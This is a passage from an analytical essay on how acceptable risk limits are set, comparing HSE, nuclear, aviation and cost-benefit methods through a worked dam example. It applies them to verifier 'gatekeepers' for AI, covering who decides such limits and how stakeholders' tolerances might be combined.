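Cost-benefit analysis replaces the question of how much risk is acceptable with smaller questions about whether particular safety measures are worth their cost. Analysts first need a price for a small reduction in the risk of death. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. HSE prefers the term "value of preventing a fatality", and in 2001 it used a benchmark of about £1 million, taken from the government's appraisal of new roads. HSE notes that the figure is not the value that society or a court would put on a real person's life.

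To derive a limit, the analyst lists the available safety measures in order of cost-effectiveness and multiplies each one's reduction in risk by the value of the harm avoided. The analyst then adopts the measures in turn until the next would cost more than it saves, and the risk that remains is the limit. For harms short of death, such as a major injury, HSE often sets a price by comparing how society rates the risk of that harm with how it rates the risk of death.

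The limit therefore depends on the price of concrete and sensors, which seems a strange basis for protecting a person. If protecting the town below one dam costs more than protecting the town below another, the method gives the two towns different limits. The limit also depends on which losses the analyst can price. HSE considers a higher value appropriate for risks that people particularly dread, and treats the calculation as only one factor in a decision.

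Shipping regulators calculated how much benefit society gets from aviation for each death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because much of the benefit, such as a scientific discovery, might never appear in anyone's revenue.

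### A fraction of everyday danger

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on existing risks, without using prices. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal was 1 in 2,000,000 a year. A parallel goal limits the risk of cancer death from the plant's operation to 0.1% of the ordinary cancer death rate. Cancer killed about 2 in 1,000 people a year, so that goal was 1 in 500,000 a year.

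This method is attractive because the background rate comes from public records and a resident can understand that living next to a reactor adds a thousandth to the risk of a fatal accident. But the 0.1% is a judgement that no statistic supports, and 1% or 0.01% would have been about as easy to defend. The method also has the odd effect of allowing a plant to add more deaths from causes that already kill more people, so the cancer limit is four times as loose as the accident limit.

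### Two limits and the space between them

Britain's figures grew out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable risk to workers and the public, and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE later extended the resulting nuclear document to industry in general. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these yearly risks of death for an individual:

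- 1 in 1,000 is the most that HSE would normally tolerate for a worker.
- 1 in 10,000 is the most for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.
- 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable for either.

Here a worker who chose the job may face ten times the risk of a neighbor who didn't choose to have the factory nearby. That factor is far smaller than Starr's 1,000, but in both cases the tolerated risk is higher for people who chose it.

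Below the upper limit, HSE still requires any risk above 1 in 1,000,000 to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would stop as soon as cost exceeded benefit. HSE bases the upper limit instead on equity, the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefits of exceeding the limit. According to Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, British industry uses these boundaries widely. Critics complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and that ALARP can stifle innovation.

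The gatekeeper's rule in Dalrymple's thesis has no equivalent of this middle region. A plan passes if its certified bound is at or below p, even if a £50 part would make it ten times safer. An AI system that searches for the most productive plan would have a strong incentive to use the whole allowance. A designer could fix this by adding a second test for plans whose certified bound lies between two limits, but the verifier would then need information about the available safer plans and their costs.

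The best-known number comes from civil aviation, where any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. According to European guidance on the rule, serious accidents had historically happened about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, an assumption the guidance calls arbitrary, and divided by 100 to get the limit for each failure.

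So the one in a billion is a past accident rate divided among kinds of failure. It also looks stricter than it is when compared with a yearly figure. For a passenger who flies 20 hours a year, 1 in 10 million an hour is 1 in 500,000 a year, which lies between HSE's two limits for the public. Anyone who copies "one in a billion" into a dam's specification needs to state the unit, such as per hour or per year, and how many kinds of failure the limit applies to. The US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. When regulators replaced these with one combined limit, they set it at 100 in a million, which kept the overall strictness about the same.

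### From deaths to other violations

Almost all these figures concern death, but a boundary violation may range from a flooded garden to the drowning of a family. Suppose that 1 resident in 100 dies when the town floods. HSE's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, would then allow a flood once in 100 years. Plan C, which floods the town once in 1,000 years, gives each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying a year, so HSE would tolerate it if it were ALARP. Plan B reduces that risk to 1 in 1,000,000, which HSE considers broadly acceptable. Someone who applied the 1 in 10,000 limit directly to floods would reject plan C and only just accept plan B.

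Neither reading is quite right, because the first gives no weight to the 99 people out of 100 who survive but lose their homes, and the second treats a flooded kitchen as being as bad as a death. Applying a limit for deaths to another harm requires judging how bad that harm is compared with death, and people may disagree. Setting a limit is harder still for violations that cause no physical harm, such as entering someone's house without permission, because accident statistics provide no starting point.

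The usual solution is to sort violations into bands by severity and set lower limits for the more severe bands. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for AI and reproduces a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, with five levels of severity and five of likelihood. The matrix describes likelihood in words such as "remote" and "improbable", but aircraft design rules assign numbers to similar bands. The right-hand half of this table applies the same hundredfold spacing to the dam, starting from an invented limit of 1 in 10,000 for a flooded home.

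| Aircraft failure | Limit per flight hour | Violation at the dam | Illustrative yearly limit | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Water in a garden | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50: fails |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Water over the doorstep of an occupied home | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000: just passes |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A metre of water in an occupied home | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 400,000: fails |

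Plan B meets the limit for the middle band but not the limits for the bands at either end. If each limit were 10 times stricter than the last, rather than 100 times, the limit for a metre of water would be 1 in 100,000 and plan B would meet it comfortably, but the limit for a garden would tighten to 1 in 1,000. Choosing the spacing is therefore as much a moral judgement as choosing the starting point. If the aim is to allow the same expected harm in each band, a hundredfold step implies that a metre of water in the house is 100 times as bad as water over the doorstep.

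### Proposed thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues set out how a company or regulator could define a risk threshold for the most capable AI models, meaning one or more pairs of a likelihood and a severity. As with the dam, someone has to define the harm first, and then weigh it against the benefits and the cost of precautions. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the absolute increase in risk that the AI causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

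They don't recommend a number, but they give two arguments for setting one. It would refer directly to the harm society might suffer, so it could bring companies' conduct closer to what the public cares about. It would also make it harder for a company with a finished model to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable, which the company has a strong incentive to do. They acknowledge that the company could instead produce a conveniently low risk estimate. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they think risk thresholds should inform decisions for now but not determine them. Developers would mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions, and use risk thresholds to help choose those levels.

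A guaranteed-safe gatekeeper goes against this advice because its limit determines whether a plan goes ahead. Its defenders can answer that a proved bound is a better basis for a decision than an expert's guess. That holds only to the extent that the world model is credible, which is hard to show for very small probabilities.

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that an AI system's probability of causing a catastrophe while it is in use falls below an acceptable threshold, "for example, 0.1%". A catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They don't derive the 0.1%, and it is very high by the standards of older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable yearly figures for accidents that kill 1,000 people, ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1 million. If the system is in use for a year, 0.1% is 1,000 times the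 highest of those figures.

AI developers have been vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Some specify a severity of harm. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI to thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. None of the 12 says what probability of such an event it would accept or documents a process for deciding.

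The scores measure what companies have written down, so a firm might have an undisclosed internal figure. They also involve some judgement, and the scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped one of the companies, G42, write its policy. Neither point much weakens the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check against the documents. But the finding describes the policies as they stood in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its policy, which had the highest overall score at 34%, in February 2026.

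AI companies may benefit from being vague, because California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a clear number would be easier to violate. Khlaaf and Myers West worry instead that companies are setting their own tolerances before any public body has agreed on one. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, which leaves open who should adopt the tolerance.

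A precise number can be reassuring even when it has no derivation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for arguing that an AI system is safe. In one sample argument, a new system is acceptable for deployment because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's risk threshold of 0.25. Nothing explains why the threshold is 0.25 or what a score of 0.25 would mean for anyone affected. The threshold isn't described as a probability, and if it were one, the organisation would be tolerating a harm that happened a quarter of the time.

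The sample is meant to illustrate the form of an argument, and Lee and colleagues say elsewhere that a safety case should justify its thresholds. But their worked case study also leaves its threshold unjustified. In it, an AI system replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%, against a permitted maximum of 5%. The measured human rate of 3.0% would have been a natural limit, and Lee and colleagues don't explain why the organisation should accept more inconsistency than it already had.

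### Two limits for one dam

Suppose the dam in the earlier example is in Britain, the town has 5,000 residents in 2,000 homes, any flood reaches the whole town, and 1 resident in 100 would die in a flood. The boundary is violated when water comes over the doorstep.

The background method starts from the existing risk of accidental death. Britain has about 14,000 accidental deaths a year, according to a figure from the safety charity RoSPA quoted in the campaign magazine Hazards. In a population of about 63 million, that is 1 in 4,500. Applying the American 0.1% limits the annual risk of death to 1 in 4.5 million. Since only 1 flooded resident in 100 dies, the limit on floods is 100 times higher, or 1 in 45,000 a year. Plan A passes, while B and C fail. The limit rises with the background accident rate, so the American rate from the 1980s would have given a limit of 1 in 20,000.

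For the cost-benefit method, the operators need the cost of a flood. Fifty deaths at HSE's £1 million each come to £50 million, and damage of £150,000 to each home adds £300 million. They start from plan C's risk of 1 in 1,000 and price two improvements:

| Reduction in yearly risk | Yearly cost | Expected yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | £60,000 | 0.0009 × £350 million = £315,000 |
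| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | £160,000 | 0.00009 × £350 million = £31,500 |

The first improvement is clearly worth buying and the second is not. The limit is therefore 1 in 10,000, and plan B just passes.

The background limit is 4.5 times as strict mainly because it doesn't take the cost of safety into account. It would be the same whether the second improvement cost £1 or £1 billion a year. It also doesn't depend on the size of the town, since it protects each resident separately, whereas doubling the population would double the savings in the table. And it counts only deaths, which make up a seventh of the flood's cost in the other calculation.

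That last difference can change which of the two limits is stricter. If good warnings meant that only 1 resident in 1,000 would die, the background limit would loosen tenfold to 1 in 4,500, and plan B would meet it easily. The cost of a flood would fall only from £350 million to £305 million, so the cost-benefit limit would stay at 1 in 10,000 and become the stricter one.

ALARP would complicate the second calculation further. The improvement the operators turned down costs about five times what it saves. If that ratio counts as grossly disproportionate, they may stop at 1 in 10,000. If the threshold is ten times, they have to buy the improvement, and the limit becomes 1 in 100,000.

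## Who decides how much risk is tolerated

The calculations behind the dam's two limits, 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 10,000, are equally sound, so whoever chooses the method largely determines the limit. The parties who might choose it have different interests. The company that built the AI system wants its plans approved, and a regulator wants to avoid a disaster it could be blamed for. Most of the public lives far from the dam, and the residents near it may have no other say in the decision.

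### What the designs leave open

Dalrymple and colleagues say only that collective deliberation should "ideally" determine the "societal risk criteria" in a specification. The formal definition doesn't mention deliberation, so a system could meet it even if the developer chose the limit alone.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind the claim that their system meets society's risk limit, and the regulator or anyone else can challenge those assumptions. The written specifications in these designs would let outsiders do the same for AI. But a resident who reads that p is 1 in 1,000 and thinks this is ten times too high would still need someone with the power to change it.

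davidad's Open Agency draft gives that power to the stakeholders. An agenda-setting system first helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. The stakeholders' weighted vote at the end is the source of authority for taking the risk, so a great deal depends on who has a vote and how much it counts. The draft settles neither. A weighted majority can replace the voting rule, but somebody has to fix the weights before a weighted majority can exist.

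The most likely decision-maker is the "founding coalition", which davidad mentions as the body that might set a time limit on the top-level policy. He doesn't list its members. Elsewhere in the draft, he hopes the strategy would leave everyone in an "implementation-adequate coalition" better off, which suggests that a party belongs if the others need it to carry out the scheme. A government with advanced chip factories would probably qualify, but people who would bear the risk and could neither help nor obstruct the scheme might not.

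Weighting the stakeholders' votes differently can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose they vote on whether to replace the dam's present rules with plan C. The people on the farms want plan C, and so do the people in the city, who would gain a little and risk almost nothing. The town would also gain, but its residents consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding too high and all vote no. There are 500 people on the farms, 5,000 in the town and 200,000 in the city, and the farms have put up most of the money.

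| Basis for the weights | Farms (yes) | Town (no) | City (yes) | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per resident | 0.2% | 2.4% | 97.3% | Passes |
| Money invested | 60% | 10% | 30% | Passes |
| Equal votes for the three groups | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Passes |
| Share of the certified risk | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% | Fails |

Every rule but the last lets the plan go ahead over the objections of the only people it puts at much risk. The last rule protects the town but would also let the town block any plan it disliked, however badly the farms needed that plan.

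*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* likens the architecture to an international organisation, and such organisations have tried several of these rules. Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, weighted votes by investment. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, a note on who should govern the first project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), tentatively proposes a coalition of democratic countries with fixed voting power, rather than one vote per person or per country. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* defends the restriction to democracies partly because they seem more likely to engage in moral reflection and compromise. That may well be true, but someone living under a dictatorship could suffer from the project's mistakes and would have no vote in it.

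### Developers and the laws that leave it to them

A developer knows its own system best. It has seen failures that never reached the public, and it can estimate what another month of testing would cost. But it earns nothing from a plan that fails the check, so it has a reason to prefer a high limit. It also hears mostly from customers and investors. At the dam, it would hear from the farms and might never speak to anyone in the town.

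Current law nevertheless leaves much of the choice to developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Companies that sign must write and justify their own criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. They normally define tiers of risk by what a model can do. They may add probability estimates, but the code doesn't set an acceptable probability.

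California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify a probability. New York's legislature went further in 2025 with a bill that forbade releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, also without a numerical limit. The governor signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

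The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 is looser still. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company has kept to its limit only after someone has chosen that limit, and the three measures don't determine who chooses it.

### The argument about an arms race

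Khlaaf and Myers West think leaving this choice to developers has already weakened safety. They argue that in established practice, society first decides how much risk it will bear in a particular use, officials turn that into a threshold, and engineers then produce evidence that the system meets it. For AI, no public body has taken the first step. Companies instead use tests of general ability and promises such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", which specify neither a probability nor what counts as a catastrophe. When anyone objects, the companies and their allies in government reply that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down.

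They find this reply hard to reconcile with the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr helped to build the Hiroshima bomb and thought Truman was right to use atomic weapons. He worked during a real arms race, yet he wanted the public to face no more risk from reactors than from ordinary life. He also thought it autocratic to give technical experts the final decision. Khlaaf and Myers West add that lower standards could defeat their own purpose, because unreliable and easily attacked models would end up inside military systems and critical infrastructure.

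Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence is strongest on the missing numbers, which the survey of 12 companies' safety policies independently confirms. Their history is less convincing. They credit American safety thresholds largely to "broad democratic deliberations", but regulators based the aviation limit of one in a billion partly on an arbitrary assumption. Starr also recommended a specific upper bound for nuclear power, which seems to exceed the role he gave technologists.

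A developer could reply that no public limit exists, so somebody has to choose one in the meantime, and critics can at least challenge a published choice. This is reasonable as long as the choice is temporary and the developer does publish it. A second reply is that refusing to deploy a system doesn't avoid the risk if a more reckless rival will deploy one instead. Suppose two firms would each tolerate a risk of 1 in 10,000 if they had no rival. Each expects the other to accept 1 in 1,000, so each releases a system with a risk of 1 in 2,000 and calls this an improvement. Together they have imposed about ten times the risk that either thought acceptable for one system. Both firms may make this argument sincerely and still raise the total risk, so it is a poor basis for letting firms set their own limits.

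Governments can better answer the charge of autocracy because voters can remove them. An elected government may accept more risk in an emergency, as governments do in war. But voters can't judge that decision if they never learn of it. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that military classification now combines with corporate secrecy to hide how companies and armed forces test these systems. A gatekeeper might weaken the case for this much secrecy. In the 2026 version of ARIA's thesis, Ammann wants proof certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information. If these worked, a government could publish its risk limit and show that a system met it while keeping the design secret.

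### What a regulator can and can't settle

A regulator can compare many companies' systems and hold all of them to one limit, so that careful companies don't lose business to less careful ones. The regulator will rarely know a new system as well as its builder does, so the duty to disclose assumptions is useful.

The regulator's incentives are mixed. If it approves a plan and the town floods, people will blame it, but few will notice the better harvests that a rejected plan would have brought. This favours a limit that is too strict. A ministry eager for investment, or an inspector hoping for a job in the industry, may favour one that is too loose.

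National regulators also don't represent foreigners. If the river continues into a neighbouring country, people there could be flooded because of a decision by officials they never elected. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that countries ratified some nuclear treaties largely because each side could verify what the others were doing. They hope that proof certificates will likewise allow parties with little trust in one another to rely on the same evidence. The two countries could then agree that plan B's yearly risk is at most 1 in 10,000 but still disagree about whether to accept it.

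### ARIA's attempt to involve the public

The most direct attempt to build public deliberation into a gatekeeper began on 15 October 2024, when Dalrymple's programme at ARIA called for proposals on "sociotechnical integration". ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams of economists, lawyers and social scientists for up to 18 months of work, starting in March 2025. It wanted to know which tools or processes, with or without AI, would best let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk thresholds for a given application.

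The call also covered ways to elicit societal risk curves from the public. Participants would have to choose a separate limit for each size of accident. A group that accepts one accident every ten years that kills one person might not accept one every thousand years that kills 100, although the average number of deaths per year is the same.

Dalrymple's programme funded six teams:

- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, on deliberative specifications
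- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick, on combining people's safety preferences
- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, on AI that follows the law
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, on better formal models of society
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, on the governance of organisations that develop advanced AI
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA research centre in Germany, on verifying safety while protecting privacy

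Ovadya's project comes closest to asking the public for a limit. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* describes two strands of work under the ARIA programme. In one, staff design deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and coordinate their use. In the other, they study how to build democratic accountability into the governance of AI organisations. *Adoption* reports no results, and ARIA's list of the teams includes no publications, so there is no public evidence yet that a deliberating group has produced a number a verifier could use.

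*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for grading how democratically people make decisions about AI. It describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, two exercises in asking the public how AI should behave, as promising first steps. For a risk limit, it matters whether a panel advises or decides. If the panel recommends a limit of 1 in 100,000 but the developer remains free to use 1 in 1,000, the developer has set the limit.

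The sociotechnical projects formally survived ARIA's change of direction. When Ammann took over, ARIA announced that contracts, funding and objectives in their part of the programme would stay the same, and she kept the subject in her thesis. But the projects lost some of their intended users. In his call, Dalrymple had envisaged that the organisation due to receive £18 million for machine learning might write the new decision-making procedures into its bylaws, and that researchers would test its governance for weaknesses. The change of direction removed both that organisation and the next round of physical applications, where residents might have had a concrete risk to discuss.

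The 18-month period that began in March 2025 ended in September 2026. ARIA had planned a second phase, which it expected to open around late 2026, with another £1 million for studying the technology's social effects. ARIA lists only a cybersecurity call as open.

In her thesis, Ammann says the specifications should be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". A vote alone wouldn't meet this standard, because voters may be badly informed and may not include the people affected. But someone has to judge what people would endorse on reflection, and a developer could easily conclude that they would endorse its own limit.

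Deliberation is supposed to reduce that guesswork. Unlike the people Fischhoff and Slovic surveyed, panel members have time to question experts and learn what 1 in 10,000 means before they answer. They are also unlikely to profit much from any one plan, but they may be too remote from it. A panel of 100 people drawn at random from a country of 68 million has less than a 1% chance of including anyone from a town of 5,000. The organisers can reserve seats for the town, but then they again have to decide how much weight to give its residents.

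AI could make deliberation cheap enough to repeat for many plans, and davidad's elicitors would work partly in this way. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, cautions that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such deliberation. When a panel sets a risk limit, the AI system that explains the dam to its members can shift the limit by its choice of comparisons, so the company whose plan is under discussion shouldn't supply that system.

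### Asking the people exposed

The town's residents know things that may be missing from the world model, such as which neighbours can't climb stairs and whether anyone hears the flood siren at night. They also have the best claim to be asked, at least if McCarthy is right about the duty to seek consent.

Requiring everyone's consent would give each resident a veto. Even if each of the 5,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agreed would be only about 0.7%. Some might also hold out for more compensation. People outside the town who need the plan, such as a farmer facing bankruptcy, would have no say.

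A majority vote in the town would be easier to win, but then 2,501 people could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood on behalf of 2,499 who had refused it. To limit this, the regulator could set a maximum risk that protects everybody, as HSE does, and let residents vote only for a stricter limit. The rule would need an exception for plans that reduce the town's existing risk. Otherwise frightened residents could reject a safer way of running the dam and keep the more dangerous one.

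### People who can't take part

Children in the town can't vote, and a long plan also affects people who haven't been born. davidad suggests that the founding coalition might let its top-level policy run for some number of decades, weighing the harm of locking the world into one policy against the time needed for a more ambitious solution to AI alignment. If it chose 30 years, a child born the day after the vote would be 29 before another vote was required.

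Shorter approvals would help. Dalrymple and colleagues describe systems that shut down or switch to a safe mode after a fixed period unless they pass verification again. They propose this to make the guarantees more reliable, but each renewal could also be an occasion to reconsider p, with people who have become adults since the last approval taking part. Forethought's proposal for an interim, time-limited arrangement has a similar advantage. But renewal can't undo irreversible harm, for example if the dam's operators poison the groundwater in the second year and the vote is in the fifth.

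Someone can speak for absent people in the meantime. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and can review their decisions but not overrule them. Such a representative can at least make voters confront harms they would prefer to ignore, but the people represented can't correct or dismiss their representative. Forethought proposes that countries outside the coalition receive major benefits from the project. These benefits are compensation, like the payments in Nozick's third option, and a country that receives them still hasn't agreed to the risk.

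Another safeguard, which doesn't require a spokesman, is to apply the limit voters demand for themselves to everyone who has no vote. If the town's adults insist on 1 in 100,000 for their own homes, the same limit applies to a village across the border and to the people who will live in the town in 30 years. Voters then can't lower their own risk by moving it onto people who have no say. The rule assumes that people without a vote would tolerate as much risk as voters do, but a child who expects to live another 70 years might not.

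## Combining stakeholders' different tolerances

Even after someone has decided who has a say, the stakeholders may name very different limits. Suppose the city would tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that the town floods, the farms 1 in 10,000, and the town itself 1 in 100,000. The gatekeeper needs one limit for the town, and the rule for combining these three figures determines whether plans B and C can go ahead.

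### Why the figures differ

The city may name a looser figure than the town only because its own homes would stay dry. Its residents might be just as strict if they lived below the dam. When stakeholders differ because they bear different harm, it is sensible to set a separate limit for each boundary and give the most weight to the people that boundary protects. Flood walls or compensation may also bring the figures closer together.

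People who face the same harm can have different attitudes to risk. Two neighbours in identical houses may agree about the chance of a flood and the damage it would do, yet only one of them may think the extra income is worth the risk. More rainfall records won't resolve this disagreement. They need a rule for combining the probabilities they would tolerate, or a bargain.

A stakeholder may also ask for a low limit because it doubts the world model's accuracy. If the town's residents think the water-level sensor fails ten times as often as the modellers assume, they will want a certified bound ten times lower to compensate. The right response is to test the sensor, because a compromise between the two failure rates would not change how reliable it is.

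Two questions help to separate these reasons. The first, for the town, is whether it would accept a flood risk known for certain to be 1 in 10,000. If it would, the dispute is about the model. The second, for the city, is whether it would accept the same risk for its own homes.

### A figure for every pair

The answers fit into a grid. Let p(i, j) be the yearly probability that stakeholder i tolerates for a violation of stakeholder j's boundary. Three stakeholders give nine figures, such as these:

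| Figure named by | For the farms' boundary | For the town's boundary | For the city's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Town | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| City | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The city tolerates 100 times as much flood risk for the town as for itself, so it is more tolerant than the town only of floods that happen elsewhere. The farms tolerate the same level of risk for everyone.

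An aggregation rule turns each column into a single limit, L(j), and a plan passes if its certified bound for every j is at most L(j). In all three plans, the risk to the farms and the city is 1 in 1,000,000, which is no higher than any figure in their columns, so the result depends on the town's column.

| Rule | Limit for the town | Plans that pass | Can one party block every plan? | Can anyone gain by misreporting? | Can a majority expose a minority? |
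|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest figure | 1 in 100,000 | A | Yes | No* | No |
| Own boundary | 1 in 100,000 | A | Yes, if every plan puts it at some risk | Only by holding out for payment | Not across groups, but possibly within one |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | A, B | No | No* | Yes |
| Logarithmic average, equal weights | 1 in 10,000 | A, B | Yes, by naming zero | Yes | Yes, to a degree |
| Bargaining | Whatever they agree | Depends on the deal | Yes, if all must agree | Yes | Not without the minority's agreement |
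| Loosest figure | 1 in 1,000 | A, B, C | No | No* | Yes, and so can a single party |

*If preferences over the limit are single-peaked, a condition explained below.

### The strictest figure and the own-boundary rule

Under the strictest rule, L(j) is the smallest p(i, j) in the column, so nobody has to accept a looser limit than the one they named. But any stakeholder, even one who faces no risk, can block every plan by naming zero. For example, a power company that would lose sales if the dam ran more efficiently could name zero for the town's boundary and present this as concern for the town. A rule that removes the incentive to lie would not help, because the company actually wants a limit of zero.

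The own-boundary rule sets L(j) equal to p(j, j) and ignores what everyone else would tolerate on j's behalf. In the example it gives the same limit as the strictest rule, because nobody names a lower figure for the town than the town itself does. The limits would differ if an outsider such as the power company named a lower figure, which the own-boundary rule would ignore. The town could still block every plan by naming zero for itself, since even plan A carries some risk, but then the party blocking the plans would at least be the one at risk of flooding.

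A group that cares only about its own safety has no reason to lie under this rule, since it gets the limit it asks for. But it does have a reason if others will pay it to relax its limit. The town might then claim to tolerate only 1 in 1,000,000 and wait for offers.

The own-boundary rule also treats "the town" as a single party. If 4,900 residents live on a hill and 100 live by the river, the hill residents can outvote the river residents and set a loose limit for both groups. Splitting the town into two stakeholders would fix this, but each added stakeholder can also block plans.

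### The median and Moulin's result

The median, or middle figure, for the town's boundary is the farms' 1 in 10,000. Plans A and B pass, and no single stakeholder can block them both. No stakeholder gains by lying about its tolerance either. The farms already have the limit they want. The town would like a stricter one, but naming 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000 leaves the farms in the middle. It could move the median only by naming a figure looser than the farms', which would leave it worse off. The same holds in reverse for the city, which wants a looser limit.

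This argument assumes that each stakeholder's preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has one favourite limit and likes a limit less as it moves away from that favourite in either direction. Under this assumption, Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified which voting rules give nobody a reason to lie when the options lie along a line and each voter reports only a favourite. If such a rule must also treat all voters alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another, it has to choose the median of the ballots, possibly after adding some fixed ballots, which must be fewer than the voters.

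Adding fixed ballots gives a regulator more choice than taking the median of the stakeholders' figures alone. With three stakeholders and two fixed ballots, the limit is the median of all five figures. If both fixed ballots are set at 0, the limit is the strictest stakeholder's figure, and if both are set at 1, it is the loosest stakeholder's figure. If the regulator sets both at 1 in 50,000, that is the limit unless all three stakeholders want a stricter one or all three want a looser one. In the town's case, the limit would then be 1 in 50,000, and plan B would not meet it.

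Single-peakedness may not hold at a real dam, because stakeholders care about plans as well as limits. Suppose only plan C would earn enough to pay for a flood wall. The town's favourite limit is still 1 in 100,000, which admits only plan A. But its second choice is 1 in 1,000, which would allow plan C and the wall, and its last choice is 1 in 10,000. If everyone reports honestly, the median is 1 in 10,000. If the town instead claims to favour 1 in 1,000, the median moves there and the town gets its second choice rather than its last.

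The grid also needs a limit for every boundary, but Moulin's theorem covers only a single line, and he left the two-dimensional case open. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers several dimensions, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that a stakeholder's favourite limit for the town doesn't depend on the limit for the city. If the city would relax the town's limit only in return for a stricter one of its own, taking the median of each column separately may again reward lying.

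The most serious objection to the median is that it lets the farms and the city impose ten times the risk that the town accepts. Counting residents rather than groups makes this worse. The city has by far the most residents, so the median resident lives there, the limit is 1 in 1,000 and plan C passes. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers who constrain an AI system report who defined the constraint and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations. That would be useful here too, since "the median stakeholder accepts 1 in 1,000" could conceal that everyone below the dam refused that risk.

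### Averages

An average uses all the figures, so it responds when the town becomes more worried. The ordinary average of the three is about 1 in 2,700, because the city's figure is so much larger than the others that it supplies nine-tenths of the total. Averaging logarithms avoids this:

log L(j) = w(1) log p(1, j) + w(2) log p(2, j) + … + w(n) log p(n, j)

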